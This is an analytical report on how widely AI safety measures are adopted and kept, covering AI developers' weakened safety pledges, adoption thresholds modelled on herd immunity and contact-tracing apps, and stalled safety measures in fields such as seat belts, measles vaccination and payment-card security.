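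Independent checking is even rarer than publication. The reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. This would count as adoption in a forecast about "external testing before release", even though staff had already been exposed to whatever risk the tests were meant to find.

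Companies seem more willing to adopt measures that they document themselves than measures that require an outsider's assessment. Similarly, far more signatories of the White House commitments joined a forum than showed that they shared risk information with the government. Because there are so few companies, this pattern is useful as a starting estimate but is not an established rule.

### How companies weakened their pledges

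Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow, because the company keeps a public change log. The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows several small retreats before the large one:

- In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, on the grounds that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.
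- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that standard's security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat would more likely come from many users getting round the safeguards than from a stolen model.

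The same revisions added new thresholds, including one for models that could help a state's weapons programme, so the policy did not simply get weaker with each version.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy changed its central promise. It removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund explain, that language implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The promise had always had an exception, which in 2023 applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

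Anthropic now commits to delay only in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

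Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For instance, it has moved protection against theft by state-level attackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic is keeping the ASL-3 safeguards it already has in place.

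Anthropic's main stated reason is that the risk depends on what all developers do, so if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also reports that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. It adds that governments have moved slowly, and that meeting the strictest security standard would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

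Opinions on the change differ. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think it broke a commitment, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but they already thought a pause unlikely, and came to prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also valued two additions, a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. They remained concerned that the company still sets its own goals and, outside narrow conditions, judges its own progress.

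This counts as abandonment, but a single score would hide that current safeguards stayed the same, the promise about future safeguards became weaker, and reporting became more extensive. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If the condition attached to a promise has never been met, years of apparent compliance are poor evidence that a company will keep the promise. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy, and the latest keeps the appendix on competitors.

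The Future of Life Institute concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or voided pledges to pause. METR's two comparisons quote enough of OpenAI's wording to check this claim in part. Under the older framework, OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below, so it had to stop developing a model that remained "critical". The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but names no risk level at which development must stop. OpenAI judged its own models under both versions, but outsiders could more easily have noticed a breach of the first. A reviewer for the institute added that the new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning.

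The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner, because it rests on the reviewers' judgement and the index's main findings don't quote either company's reasons. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in both companies' frameworks, and quoted Meta's promise to "stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk. Both accounts could be right, because METR recorded whether a condition was present, while the reviewers judged how strictly it would bind the company. Meta has also since issued a second version of its framework under a new name, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so it may have made the change after METR's count.

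Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own. Anthropic's retreat can't explain OpenAI's revision, which came ten months earlier. It could explain later changes at other companies, but so could pressure that all the companies face.

According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. This is one of the few cases in which a company kept a voluntary restriction at a known and substantial cost, and it is evidence that companies don't always drop promises that become expensive.

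In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also announced, within days of each other, that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause as well. All three made a pause conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until the proposals specify these things, a company could continue at full speed for years without breaking its word, and forecasters could not score its compliance.

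## How much adoption would be enough

The best-known threshold for how much adoption is enough is epidemiology's herd immunity threshold, the share of a population that must be immune before an infection stops spreading. The ways people have used and misread it also apply to thresholds for AI safety measures.

### The herd-immunity threshold

The calculation starts from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose that a share v of the population is immune and that people mix at random. A share v of the people who would have caught the infection then can't catch it, so each case leads to only R0 × (1 − v) new ones. The infection declines if that number is below 1:

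R0 × (1 − v) < 1, so v > 1 − 1/R0

If R0 is 4, more than three-quarters of the population must be immune. The threshold rises with R0, which is why measles requires such high vaccination rates.

Vaccines rarely protect everyone who receives them. As Fine, Eames and Heymann explain in *Herd Immunity* (2011), if a vaccine protects only a proportion E of recipients, the share of people to vaccinate becomes:

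(1 − 1/R0) ÷ E

With an R0 of 4 and a vaccine that works in 90 percent of people, the vaccination threshold is 83 percent. With a vaccine that works in 70 percent, the threshold is 107 percent, so vaccinating everybody would not stop the infection. Depth of adoption matters for AI measures in the same way that effectiveness matters for vaccines. If companies carry out a precaution badly enough, the risk can stay above its target even when all of them have adopted it.

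The formula gives a sharp threshold because it assumes that people meet at random, are equally likely to catch the infection and pass it on, and are vaccinated at random. Fine and colleagues give an example in which these assumptions fail. Each case in a high-risk group infects five others in that group, and each case in a low-risk group infects one other. R0 is 5, so the formula gives a threshold of 80 percent. But only the high-risk group can sustain a growing outbreak, so immunising 80 percent of that group would be enough. If the group makes up a quarter of the population, that is 20 percent of everyone. Immunising the whole low-risk group and a fifth of the high-risk group would also produce 80 percent coverage, but each high-risk case would still infect four others.

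Differences between people can raise or lower the herd immunity threshold. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, studied immunity that people acquire by catching COVID-19. With an R0 of 2.5, the threshold fell from 60 percent (1 − 1/R0) to 43 percent once their model accounted for age and sociability, because the most active people catch the virus first. They offered the lower figure as an illustration, not an estimate. In models with households, by contrast, 1 − 1/R0 is only a lower bound on the threshold, according to *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*. Fine and colleagues advise managers of vaccination programmes to be wary of target thresholds and to aim for 100 percent coverage, knowing that they will fall short.

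Even where the assumptions hold, the threshold is only the coverage at which outbreaks stop growing, and lower coverage can still prevent a great deal of harm. In the simplest model, with an R0 of 2.5, an unchecked outbreak eventually infects about 89 percent of the population. Immunising 30 percent beforehand, half the threshold, lowers that to about 50 percent. Roughly a third of the reduction is among people who were never immunised.

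### Contact-tracing apps and the 60 percent figure

In 2020 many governments planned phone apps that would record which users had been near each other and warn them if one became infected. *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020) simulated such an app for the British health service. The model city had one million people. After a 35-day lockdown, everyone returned to normal mixing except people over 70, who kept isolating. The phones registered 80 percent of contacts between users. Everyone who received a warning went into quarantine, and 2 percent of them left it early each day. Under these assumptions, the app suppressed the epidemic if 80 percent of smartphone users, or 56 percent of the population, used it.

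The University of Oxford, where most of the team worked, said publicly that the app could stop the epidemic if approximately 60 percent of the population used it, and added in the next sentence that lower numbers would also help. Many readers missed or left out the second point. According to a policy briefing from City, University of London, epidemiologists predicted that an app would be effective "only" with at least 60 percent adoption. LF Public Health (2020), a group that supports open-source health software, complained that the figure had acquired "a mind of its own".

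The misreading was easy to make, because an app of this kind works only when both people in a contact have it. Christophe Fraser, the senior Oxford researcher on the project, had himself expected little from low uptake. He told MIT Technology Review, in a passage reproduced in jmason.ie's *Links for 2020-06-06* (2020), that if 10 percent of people use the app, it can detect only 10 percent of 10 percent of contacts, or 1 percent. The simulations gave a better result than he expected, and Hinch and colleagues found that deaths fell roughly in a straight line as uptake rose. They attributed this to two opposing effects. The share of contacts detected grows with the square of uptake, so the first users add little detection. But cases multiply, so even a small cut in transmission prevents many later infections.

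The app for England and Wales launched on 24 September 2020. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, put regular use at about 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population, which is half the level in the Oxford simulation. They estimated in two ways how many cases the app averted by the end of December:

| Method | Cases averted | Range | Share of cases that would otherwise have occurred |
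|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling from the app's warnings | 284,000 | 108,000 to 450,000 | 13% |
| Comparing neighbouring areas with different uptake | 594,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 | 24% |

The first method was based on 1.7 million warnings. About 6 percent of the people warned later tested positive, and Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61 percent of the infections they would have caused. That assumption is shaky, since survey estimates of how many people followed quarantine rules ranged from 11 percent to more than 80 percent. The second method compared adjacent local authorities that had similar case numbers before the launch. It implied that each extra percentage point of uptake cut cases by 2.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent under the first method.

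Nobody assigned the app to areas at random, so people in areas with more users may also have been more careful in other ways. Wymant and colleagues acknowledge that their second estimate would then be too high. Several of them had also worked on the simulation used to argue for the app, so they were evaluating a measure they had recommended. The best reason to believe in a real effect comes from an update to the app's settings in late October. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the update made the app send 2.9 times as many warnings per case and that the estimated effect grew 2.4 to 2.8 times. Some of that growth follows automatically from the first method, which counts warnings, but the comparison of neighbouring areas also showed a larger effect after the update.

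Effective coverage may have been even lower than 28 percent. Kendall and colleagues count about 13.5 million active users, or 23 percent of the population, in December 2020, after a new version had fixed errors in the usage data. Over the app's first year, between 12 and 29 percent of active users had contact tracing switched off. They estimate that tracing through the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in that year.

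This evidence is consistent with the 56 percent figure. England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases and 32,500 deaths in the last months of 2020, despite a short national lockdown, so an app at half the recommended uptake clearly did not suppress the epidemic. But the evidence contradicts the belief that an app with less than 60 percent uptake is useless. Hinch and colleagues had calculated the uptake sufficient to stop the epidemic with few other precautions in place, and many readers mistook this for the minimum needed for any benefit. A government that made the same mistake might have abandoned an app that went on to save thousands of lives.

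But reaching a given level of uptake does not guarantee a benefit. About 38 percent of Icelanders had downloaded Iceland's contact-tracing app by May 2020, the highest share anywhere at the time, but the official in charge of contact tracing said it "wasn't a game changer" (Fortune, 2020).

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

An epidemic involves so many people that any one of them hardly changes the total. There are few frontier developers, and a single one may decide the outcome. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished in 1983 between three ways in which separate efforts can add up to shared protection. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the walls of a city:

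- Total effort: the strength of a single wall depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- Weakest link: attackers come over at the lowest point, so protection depends on whoever built least.
- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Under total effort, each adopter reduces the risk somewhat, and any threshold depends on how much risk people will accept. Under weakest link, adoption brings little benefit until it is close to 100 percent. Under best shot, a single adopter can be enough.

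The incentives also differ. Varian shows that under total effort, whoever gains most relative to the cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under weakest link, members gain nothing by free-riding, because doing less lowers protection for everyone, including themselves. They also gain nothing by doing more than the least careful member, so a group can get stuck at any level up to the most that its least motivated member would choose. Varian also finds that if members' costs differ, protection tends to fall as more of them join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with high costs. The number of companies able to train dangerous models would matter for the same reason.

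Experiments conflict on how well people do in weakest-link situations. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as the theory predicts. Yet *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which tests AI systems on weakest-link games, cites earlier studies in which people settled at an effort of only 3 or 4 out of 10 within five to ten rounds. The order of play may explain much of the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players moved in turn, and Varian's analysis shows that players who can see what others have done have no reason to settle for a poor outcome. In the game that produced the low effort, everyone chooses at once. AI companies can see each other's published frameworks,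 but they can't easily see how well a rival guards its model weights, so security is probably closer to the game with simultaneous choices.

*Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) applies the three cases to software. One careless programmer can introduce a bug (weakest link), finding flaws depends on the testers' combined work (total effort), and the design depends on the best architect (best shot). AI measures can be sorted in a similar way, though the sorting takes judgement and several measures fit more than one case.

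| AI measure | Closest case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Weakest link | A thief needs only one copy of a capable enough model and can pick the easiest target |
| Blocking requests for help with weapons | Weakest link | A determined user can move to the most permissive model that is able to help |
| Marking AI-generated images | Total effort for everyday images, weakest link for deliberate deception | Each tool that adds marks covers more images, but a deceiver can choose a tool that adds none |
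| Reporting incidents | Total effort | Each report adds to what other companies can learn |
| Inventing a better safety test | Best shot, until others have to use it | One good test is enough to copy, but an unused test reduces no risk |

The first two rows apply only to developers whose models could do the harm. A developer with a weak model can skip these measures without reducing protection, though that may no longer be true a year later. A frontier safety framework combines several of the measures in the table, so it doesn't fit in a single row. If twelve of twenty signatories have published frameworks, that could therefore be substantial progress on one risk and almost none on another.

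### Ten developers

Some risks come from accidents that could happen at any developer, with no attacker looking for the weakest one. An invented example shows how such risks add up. Ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and a safety measure cuts that to 0.2 percent. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance that all ten avoid one. With eight adopters, that is:

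1 − (0.998⁸ × 0.98²) ≈ 5.5%

The next table gives the results for other levels of adoption. In the last column, the two developers that adopt last each start with a 10 percent risk, which the measure would cut to 1 percent.

| Adopters | Yearly risk if all ten start at 2% | Yearly risk if the last two start at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Eight | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Ten | 2.0% | 3.5% |

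When all ten developers are alike, each adopter lowers the total risk by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, with no sudden drop at any point. Six adopters bring the total below 10 percent and nine bring it below 5 percent, but even ten can't bring it below 1 percent. How much the measure reduces each developer's risk matters as much as how many developers adopt it. If it only halved each developer's risk, adoption by all ten would leave a total of 9.6 percent, which is worse than full-strength adoption by six.

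Coverage of 80 percent is much less reassuring when the holdouts are the riskiest developers. The eight adopters then remove about a third of the total risk, compared with 70 percent when all developers are equally risky. If only the two riskiest developers had adopted, coverage would have been 20 percent, but the total risk would have fallen further, to 16.6 percent.

Holdouts are often riskier than adopters. People who skip seat belts, for example, also tend to drive more dangerously. Similarly, an AI company that cares little about safety may skip the measure and neglect other precautions too. But a small company may hold out because its models can't yet do much damage, which would make it less risky than the adopters. Forecasters therefore have to estimate holdouts' risk separately from adopters'.

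The other fragile assumption is that developers' failures are independent. Developers who rely on the same flawed technique could fail together, and ten adopters would then provide less protection than calculated. Adoption can also shift risk towards the holdouts, for example if customers who dislike the safeguards switch to developers without them. The 2 percent figure would then rise for the holdouts as it fell for the adopters.

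### Stating a threshold for an AI measure

A statement such as "80 percent of developers must adopt" is too vague to test. A usable threshold has to name the harm, the level of risk that counts as acceptable, and the developers in the denominator. It also needs a minimum depth of adoption and an assumption about the holdouts. For the invented example, it could read as follows:

If ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a safety measure removes nine-tenths of that risk, at least nine of them must carry out the measure in full to keep the combined yearly chance of a serious accident below 5 percent. This assumes that accidents are independent. If two of the developers start at 10 percent instead, all ten must adopt the measure.

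The forecaster should also say what happens below the threshold, to avoid repeating the confusion over the apps. In the example, five adopters would still cut the yearly risk from 18.3 to 10.5 percent if all ten started with the same risk. For a weakest-link risk such as theft, the forecaster might have to say that partial coverage brings little benefit unless it includes every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model.

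No published threshold for how widely an AI safety measure must be adopted appears to have empirical support. The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks apply to one company at a time and don't specify how many companies need to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind implied an adoption threshold of 100 percent, at least among leading developers, when they discussed a conditional pause in 2026 that would require all well-resourced developers to stop together. That threshold is reasonable if the least careful developer determines the risk, but nobody has measured how much risk would remain if one developer stayed out.

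For frequent harms, researchers could gather the kind of evidence that Wymant and colleagues had. For instance, if platforms begin marking AI-generated images at different times, researchers should be able to compare how often each platform's users fall for fakes before and after. No such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened, so any threshold for preventing one will rest on assumed probabilities like the 2 percent above. A forecaster should publish that threshold as a range, along with the assumptions that affect it most.

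## Where safety measures have stalled in other fields

The longest record of any AI safety measure covers about three years, which is too short to show where adoption tends to stop. Older measures in other fields have longer records. Seat belts, measles vaccination and hospital hand hygiene depend on individuals, while pollution codes, payment-card security and web encryption depend mostly on companies. In all six cases, adoption or compliance has at some point stalled, fallen or been far below what the rules call for, but the levels range from a few percent to more than 90 percent.

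### Seat belts

By 1994, 47 American states had some kind of seat belt law, but only 58 percent of people wore a belt, as Polson, Werth and Enriquez report in *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*. For the survey of that name, trained observers go to randomly chosen roads every year and record whether each driver and front passenger has a shoulder belt across the body, without stopping anyone or asking questions. *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, covers 143,212 people in 120,206 vehicles. The table combines its figures with the 1994 figure.

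| Year | People wearing belts | Unbelted share of daytime front-seat deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 58% | Not given |
| 2012 | 86.1% | 41.0% |
| 2016 | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| 2020 | 90.3% | 41.8% |
| 2024 | 91.2% | 39.7% |
| 2025 | 91.3% | Not yet available |

Americans' seat belt use has been nearly flat since 2016, partly because few people remain to be persuaded and partly because those who remain, unlike the last of Iowa's corn farmers, have become harder to persuade. The share of people not wearing belts shrank by about 6 percent a year between 1994 and 2016, from 42 percent to 9.9 percent, but by only 1 to 2 percent a year from 2016 to 2025. The survey's margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the recent rate could be zero or as high as 4 percent, but it is very probably lower than before.

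Stronger laws seem to help. Belt use in 2025 was 91.9 percent in the 35 states and the District of Columbia where police can stop a car just because someone inside is unbelted. It was 88.7 percent in the other 15 states, where police need another reason to stop the car or, in New Hampshire, adults may ride unbelted. The gap of about three points is probably a poor estimate of a stronger law's effect, because the two groups differ in other ways and the margins of error overlap. Use in the western states was 96.2 percent, so 91 percent is not a limit on what people will accept.

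The national figure may also slightly overstate seat belt use. Observers work in daylight in early June, just after a yearly police campaign called Click It or Ticket, and they watch only the front seats. NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026) confirms that people in the back still wear belts less often.

The people who hold out account for far more deaths than their numbers suggest. In 2024 they were 8.8 percent of front-seat occupants but 39.7 percent of those killed in daytime. Comparing the odds gives their risk of death relative to belted people:

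(0.397 ÷ 0.603) ÷ (0.088 ÷ 0.912) ≈ 6.8

Not wearing a belt explains only part of this. According to the National Safety Council, a belt cuts the risk of death by 45 percent in the front of a car and 60 percent in the front of a light truck, so going without one multiplies the risk by about 1.8 in a car and 2.5 in a truck. The remaining factor of roughly three or four has to come from how and where these people travel, and in which vehicles. The two sets of data don't match perfectly, since observers record belt use in ordinary traffic and the deaths come from crash records, but this mismatch is unlikely to explain a factor that large.

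The last few percentage points of coverage can therefore matter much more to a forecaster than the first few. If everyone killed unbelted in 2024 had worn a belt, and belts had protected them as well as they protect others, daytime front-seat deaths would have been 18 to 24 percent lower, even though belt use would have risen by less than nine points.

### Measles vaccination

Every American state requires children to be vaccinated against measles before they start school, and PBS's *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high* credits these requirements with keeping vaccination rates high for years. The usual goal is 95 percent, the level at which a community has robust herd immunity against measles. The country met that goal in 2019–20, when 95.2 percent of kindergartners had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Coverage then fell to 92.7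 percent in 2023–24 and 92.5 percent the next year, according to CIDRAP's *US childhood vaccination rates continue to fall, CDC data show*.

Coverage among American kindergartners was 92.4 percent in 2025–26, the latest year available, according to *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) from the CDC, the American public health agency. That is a fall of 2.8 percentage points from 95.2 percent, and it means the share of children without documented vaccination rose by more than half, from 4.8 to 7.6 percent. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) reports that all but eleven states are now below 95 percent.

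Much of the decline happened within the rules. States allow exemptions for medical reasons, and most also allow them for religious or personal ones. In 2025–26, 4.2 percent of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so nonmedical exemptions account for the whole rise. A family that obtains an exemption complies with the law but doesn't adopt the measure. Compliance can therefore stay the same while coverage falls, and a forecaster who tracks only violations would miss the decline.

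Exemptions don't explain the whole gap. About 280,000 kindergartners attended school without documentation of a complete MMR series, while about 155,000 had an exemption. At least 125,000 children therefore had neither. Some of them may have been vaccinated but lacked the paperwork. If schools had obtained proof of vaccination from every child without an exemption, national coverage would have been at least 95.8 percent, above the goal. Many states would still have missed it, because 24 have exemption rates above 5 percent.

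The consequences are already visible in measles cases. By 14 August 2026, CDC had confirmed 2,566 cases that year, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025, and 93 percent of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, according to HealthDay's *Kindergarten Vaccine Exemptions Hit Record High, New CDC Data Shows*. The national trend has not yet reversed. Doctors give the first dose at around age one, and children start kindergarten about four years later, so next year's kindergarten figure will mostly reflect choices that families have already made.

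This case shows why a plateau shouldn't be treated as permanent. High coverage depended on few people using the exemptions, which had been in the law all along. In 2019, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that coverage would stay high, given its record over many years and the legal requirement in every state.

### Hand hygiene in hospitals

Under hospital guidelines, staff should clean their hands before and after contact with a patient, because hands carry infections from one patient to the next. Compliance is often low, even though staff know the reason for the rule and most of the equipment is cheap. The *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines* (2010) found a median compliance rate of 40 percent across 96 studies from industrialised countries.

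That median may understate compliance on a typical ward, because 65 of the 96 studies took place in intensive care, where compliance was lower than elsewhere. The reviewers also judged the studies' methods to be weak and often poorly described, and the data included staff's own reports of their behaviour as well as direct observation. The median is good evidence that compliance was often low before 2009. But because it summarises many hospitals at different times and doesn't follow the same hospitals over the years, it can't show when compliance stopped rising or whether it had ever been higher.

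People also wash their hands more often when they are being watched. Estimates of the increase range from about 4 percent in one intensive care study to 65 percent, with a median of about 36 percent, and they too come from weak studies. *Hand hygiene compliance by direct observation in physicians and nurses* (2022) describes direct observation as the gold standard despite its biases, and cites earlier work suggesting that hidden observers get more accurate results. If a hospital announces an inspection and then records a rise in compliance, the rise may only reflect staff reacting to being watched. Two hospitals that both report 70 percent compliance may also have very different actual rates if only one of them used hidden observers.

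It is also unclear what level of hand hygiene compliance a hospital should aim for. Hospitals had measured compliance for decades without agreeing on how much was enough, so *Hand hygiene compliance in the prevention of hospital acquired infections* (2021) set out to find the rate associated with the fewest infections. A manager who asks for 100 percent has a simple rule to teach but can't tell whether going from 60 to 80 percent prevents more infections than going from 80 to 100.

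### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. In US polls, favourable opinions of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices for safety and pollution.

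All members were therefore formally covered from the start, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little this required. The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but let them set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by cutting emissions or using less office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, and no outsider had to check it.

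King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members made up around a tenth of the firms but had about a third of the plants, because they tended to be large. The association's members as a whole produced more than half of the industry's output. Membership has not grown much since. It stood at 191 companies in 2000, and more than 150 took part in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*.

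King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, and recorded how far the actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and in the simplest comparison they then improved more slowly than non-members.

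A second comparison looked at the same companies before and after they joined or left the programme, which controls for fixed differences between companies. It found no significant effect in either direction. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a forecaster who looked only at members would have seen large improvements and might have credited the programme with them.

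Later researchers agreed on much of this but questioned the method. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the second comparison relied on the few plants that changed status and on very unreliable company reports of production. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. In the first comparison, companies that expected trouble cutting pollution may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

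They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing about that plant's own pollution had changed. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme should give a fairer estimate. An early draft found no reduction in pollution relative to output, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in several versions of the analysis. The final estimate was an increase of about 15 percent. The approach relies on the debatable assumption that a company doesn't transfer cleaner technology between its plants, but the result still offers no evidence that the programme reduced pollution.

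Estimates suggest that the programme did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Much of the harm from an accident falls on the company itself, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the public, which may be why the programme could reduce accidents but not pollution.

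Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found evidence that after the programme began, an accident at one company did less damage to the others. Limiting this damage was one of the programme's purposes, and it gave companies a reason to stay in whether or not their emissions fell.

#### Deadlines, audits and expulsions

The association gradually tightened the programme. Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members at first had no deadline, and that only a hired consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of laggards to a committee. In 2000 it decided to rank members on some parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Outside verification was optional, and about half the members had gone through it by July 2000. The verifiers checked,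 for example, whether a company had a plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The association maintained that it had never expelled anyone, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure.

King and Lenox had concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. Researchers could test part of that idea after the association made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions in a sample of 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results count against assuming that an audit requirement alone will change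 what companies do, though they don't show that audits are useless. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists several reductions in members' emissions since 2017 but doesn't compare members with non-members.

Chemical distributors enforced their rules more strictly. Their association launched its own code in 1991, suspended several members for missing the first reporting deadline, and terminated three memberships in 1995. Nine more companies lost their membership after refusing on-site audits by an independent firm. Nash attributes the difference to the distributors' relationship with Responsible Care members, whose products they sold. Those members were already auditing the distributors and could take their business elsewhere, and the distributors wanted one strict audit in place of many separate ones. This case shows that an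 industry body can expel members when customers care about the result, though Nash notes that nobody had yet studied whether the stricter code improved safety.

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with a large reduction in accident risk, and stress that the government regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

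### Payment-card security

Companies that accept card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, whose twelve requirements range from encrypting card numbers to testing networks for weaknesses. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) explains that companies must keep every applicable control in place continuously. An assessor checks the controls once a year. Verizon, which sells these assessments, also checks many clients a few months before their annual assessment, and these interim results show how many companies have kept their controls working since the last one.

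| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.4% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |

The first figure follows from Digital Transactions' report that 80 percent of companies failed the interim check. The 2017 figure comes from Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018), which describes the drop as the end of six years of improvement. Security Management's *Payment Problems* identifies 2016 as the peak and 2019 as the third yearly fall in a row. The 2020 figure is from Verizon (2022).

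According to Violino (2015), only 29 percent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing their annual assessment. Some companies attend to their controls only as the assessment approaches, an attitude Verizon describes as "fire and forget". The requirement to test security regularly, which is never finished, was consistently the hardest to sustain. A forecaster who used the annual results would see high and stable coverage and could miss the lapses between assessments.

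The swings look less dramatic given the all-or-nothing scoring. If a company has to meet twelve requirements, and each has the same independent chance p of being met, the chance of full compliance is p¹². Full compliance of 55.4 percent then corresponds to about 95 percent for each requirement, and 27.9 percent to about 90 percent. This is only an illustration, since failures cluster in badly run companies, but it shows how a modest decline in the upkeep of individual controls could halve the rate of full compliance. Any AI measure that requires a company to do many things at once would be just as sensitive.

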